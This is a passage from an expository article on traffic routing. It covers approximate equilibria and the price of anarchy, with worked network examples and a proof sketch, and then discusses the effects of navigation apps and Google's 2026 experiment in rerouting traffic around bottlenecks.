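Their main example is a chain of ten Pigou networks, in which each driver chooses ten times between a narrow road, whose travel time x equals the traffic on it, and a long road that always takes time 1. At equilibrium, every driver takes all ten narrow roads, for a total time of 10. Now divide the unit of traffic into ten equal groups, and let each group take the long road in a different network. Every narrow road then carries 0.9 units and takes time 0.9. Each trip takes 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, while a driver who took every narrow road would need 9. Each driver's route is therefore 1.1 per cent slower than the fastest one available, but 9 per cent faster than at equilibrium.

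One can continue in the same way and let each driver take two, three or five long roads, spread evenly over the chain.

| Long roads per driver | Each trip | Fastest route | Tolerance needed | Saving against the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8 | 5% | 16% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7 | 12.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 50% | 25% |

The last row is the social optimum. Its drivers would have to ignore a route that takes two thirds as long as theirs, and few people would keep doing that.

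The square root appears because each driver's sacrifice is much smaller than the benefit. Suppose drivers take the long road in a small fraction δ of the networks. Every narrow road becomes faster by δ, so trips shorten by a fraction of about δ. A driver gives up δ on each long road and does so in a fraction δ of the networks, so the sacrifice is about δ² of the trip. A tolerance of ε therefore allows a saving of about √ε.

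A short proof shows that no network with linear costs can do better. Let x be the equilibrium and y an ε-approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium inequality says that the sum of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) is at least 0. The tolerance means that C(y) is at most 1 + ε times the sum of c_e(y_e) x_e, because the drivers in y are nearly on the fastest routes at their own travel times. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

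sum over all edges e of (c_e(y_e) − c_e(x_e))(y_e − x_e) ≤ ε · sum over all edges e of c_e(y_e) x_e.

With ε = 0, this is the argument that two equilibria have the same edge costs. No term on the left is negative, so if ε is small, the two patterns must be close. If the travel time on an edge is lower in y by a fraction q, then with linear costs the load is lower by a fraction of at least q, so the edge adds at least q² x_e c_e(x_e) to the left-hand side. Let δ be the fraction of the social cost that drivers in x would save if they kept their routes but had the travel times of y. Averaging over the edges shows that the left-hand side is at least δ² C(x). The right-hand side is at most ε(1 − δ) C(x), so δ is at most √ε. The true saving is at most δ, because at the travel times of y, the pattern y costs at least as much as x.

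With costs of degree d, a drop of q in the travel time requires a drop of only about q/d in the load, so the same steps give √(dε). Cheng and Jiang also derive the exact limits. For a tolerance of 1 per cent, the largest possible saving is 8.6 per cent with linear costs and 17 per cent with costs of degree 4.

The tolerance can do equal damage. Suppose nineteen roads form a ring, and each takes time x when it carries x units of traffic. Nineteen groups of one unit each have two routes, where a route is a permitted set of roads. A group can use ten neighbouring ring roads, with a different starting point for each group, or the other nine ring roads and a private road that always takes 9. If all groups use their private roads, each ring road carries 9 units and every trip takes 9 · 9 + 9 = 90. The ten-road routes would also take 90, so this is an equilibrium. If all groups use ten ring roads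 instead, every trip takes 100, and the alternative takes 9 · 10 + 9 = 99. Drivers who overlook a difference of 1 per cent can therefore end up with trips 11 per cent longer than at equilibrium.

The effect is smaller on series-parallel networks, which consist only of parts joined in series or in parallel. If no route has more than h edges, the largest saving for small ε is about hε, and Kleer and Schäfer showed that the largest increase is ε. The chain of ten Pigou networks is series-parallel, and its saving of 9 per cent at a tolerance of 1.1 per cent is consistent with this limit. A single Pigou network would save only 1.1 per cent at the same tolerance. For the saving to stay on the order of √ε as ε shrinks, the chain has to grow longer. Networks with cross links, like Braess's, can achieve this without long routes, and Cheng and Jiang construct some in which no route has more than three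 edges. City streets have many cross links, so the smaller limit does not apply to them.

These results also affect how far one can trust a computed price of anarchy. The proof needs the tolerance to hold only on average over all drivers, and the stopping test of the Frank–Wolfe method measures this average. If the software stops when drivers could still save one part in 10,000 of their travel time, the computed social cost could be wrong by about 2 per cent for costs of degree 4, four times the loss found for Sioux Falls. An error this large would need an unfavourable network, but ruling out an error of 0.5 per cent requires reducing the possible saving to about six parts in a million.

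### Navigation apps

Because drivers tolerate slightly slower routes, a navigation app can recommend the ones that are better for traffic as a whole. So far, apps have mostly looked for the fastest route for each user, which has made some places worse off. In 2017, according to *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested motorways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways.

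The same researchers simulated cities, varying the share of vehicles that follow a navigation service from 0 to 100 per cent, while the others choose roughly the fastest route themselves. At high adoption rates, the vehicles use fewer roads. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, the journal version, reports that the routes of different services overlap by 68 to 97 per cent, so the choice of app makes little difference. If everyone follows similar advice, it can cause congestion by concentrating traffic on the same roads.

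A study of Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics suggests that navigation apps help people who would otherwise drive by habit. According to the summary in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, drivers who kept to their usual routes during the Games would have needed up to 7 per cent more time than under either selfish or altruistic routing. The review considers the extra benefit of altruistic routing unclear. If that benefit is small, most of the loss in Rio came from drivers being out of equilibrium rather than from the equilibrium itself.

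### Google's rerouting experiment

Google has tested deliberate rerouting on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), by two of the company's engineers, describes the experiment, whose results appeared in Nature Cities in June 2026. In each of ten large US cities, the team chose about 100 road segments that regularly became bottlenecks. Google Maps then treated trips through these segments as more costly than they were, so it recommended another route whenever one with a similar travel time and similar kinds of road existed. The extra cost works like a toll inside the routing software, but drivers pay nothing and lose little time.

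The experiment ran for six months, and each city alternated between the modified and the normal algorithm on consecutive days. Switching the whole city at once compares days with and without the changed traffic. Randomizing individual trips would have failed, because drivers given the normal advice use the same roads and also benefit when others leave them.

The modified algorithm changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of observed trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 per cent, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Over all segments that lost or gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at the morning and afternoon peaks. These overall speed gains matter more because they include the roads that took the diverted cars. In Atlanta, the diverted trips moved from the central motorway to many roads around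 the edge of the city, each gaining only a little traffic.

Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), quoting a report by SFGate, adds that travel times fell by 0.7 per cent and that the gain was largest where the team targeted motorways. In cities such as Los Angeles, speeds on those roads rose by about 4.6 per cent. Such gains from so few changed trips are consistent with travel times that rise steeply as traffic increases. Under the BPR formula, a road at twice its practical capacity becomes 2 per cent faster if it loses 0.7 per cent of its cars.

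The two accounts give different figures for emissions. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 tons a year, the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

The experiment measures improvement over the normal Google Maps advice, and neither the equilibrium nor the optimum is known for any of these cities, so it cannot show how much of the price of anarchy the rerouting removed. The gains are small compared with the 11 per cent rise in speeds inside New York's charging zone, but the Google team did not change the number of trips and changed few routes.

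The experiment also could not measure how people would respond to permanently faster roads, because the algorithm changed from day to day. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that the team "only operated at the margin" because a method that worked too well would attract more drivers and cancel the gains. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the rerouted drivers.
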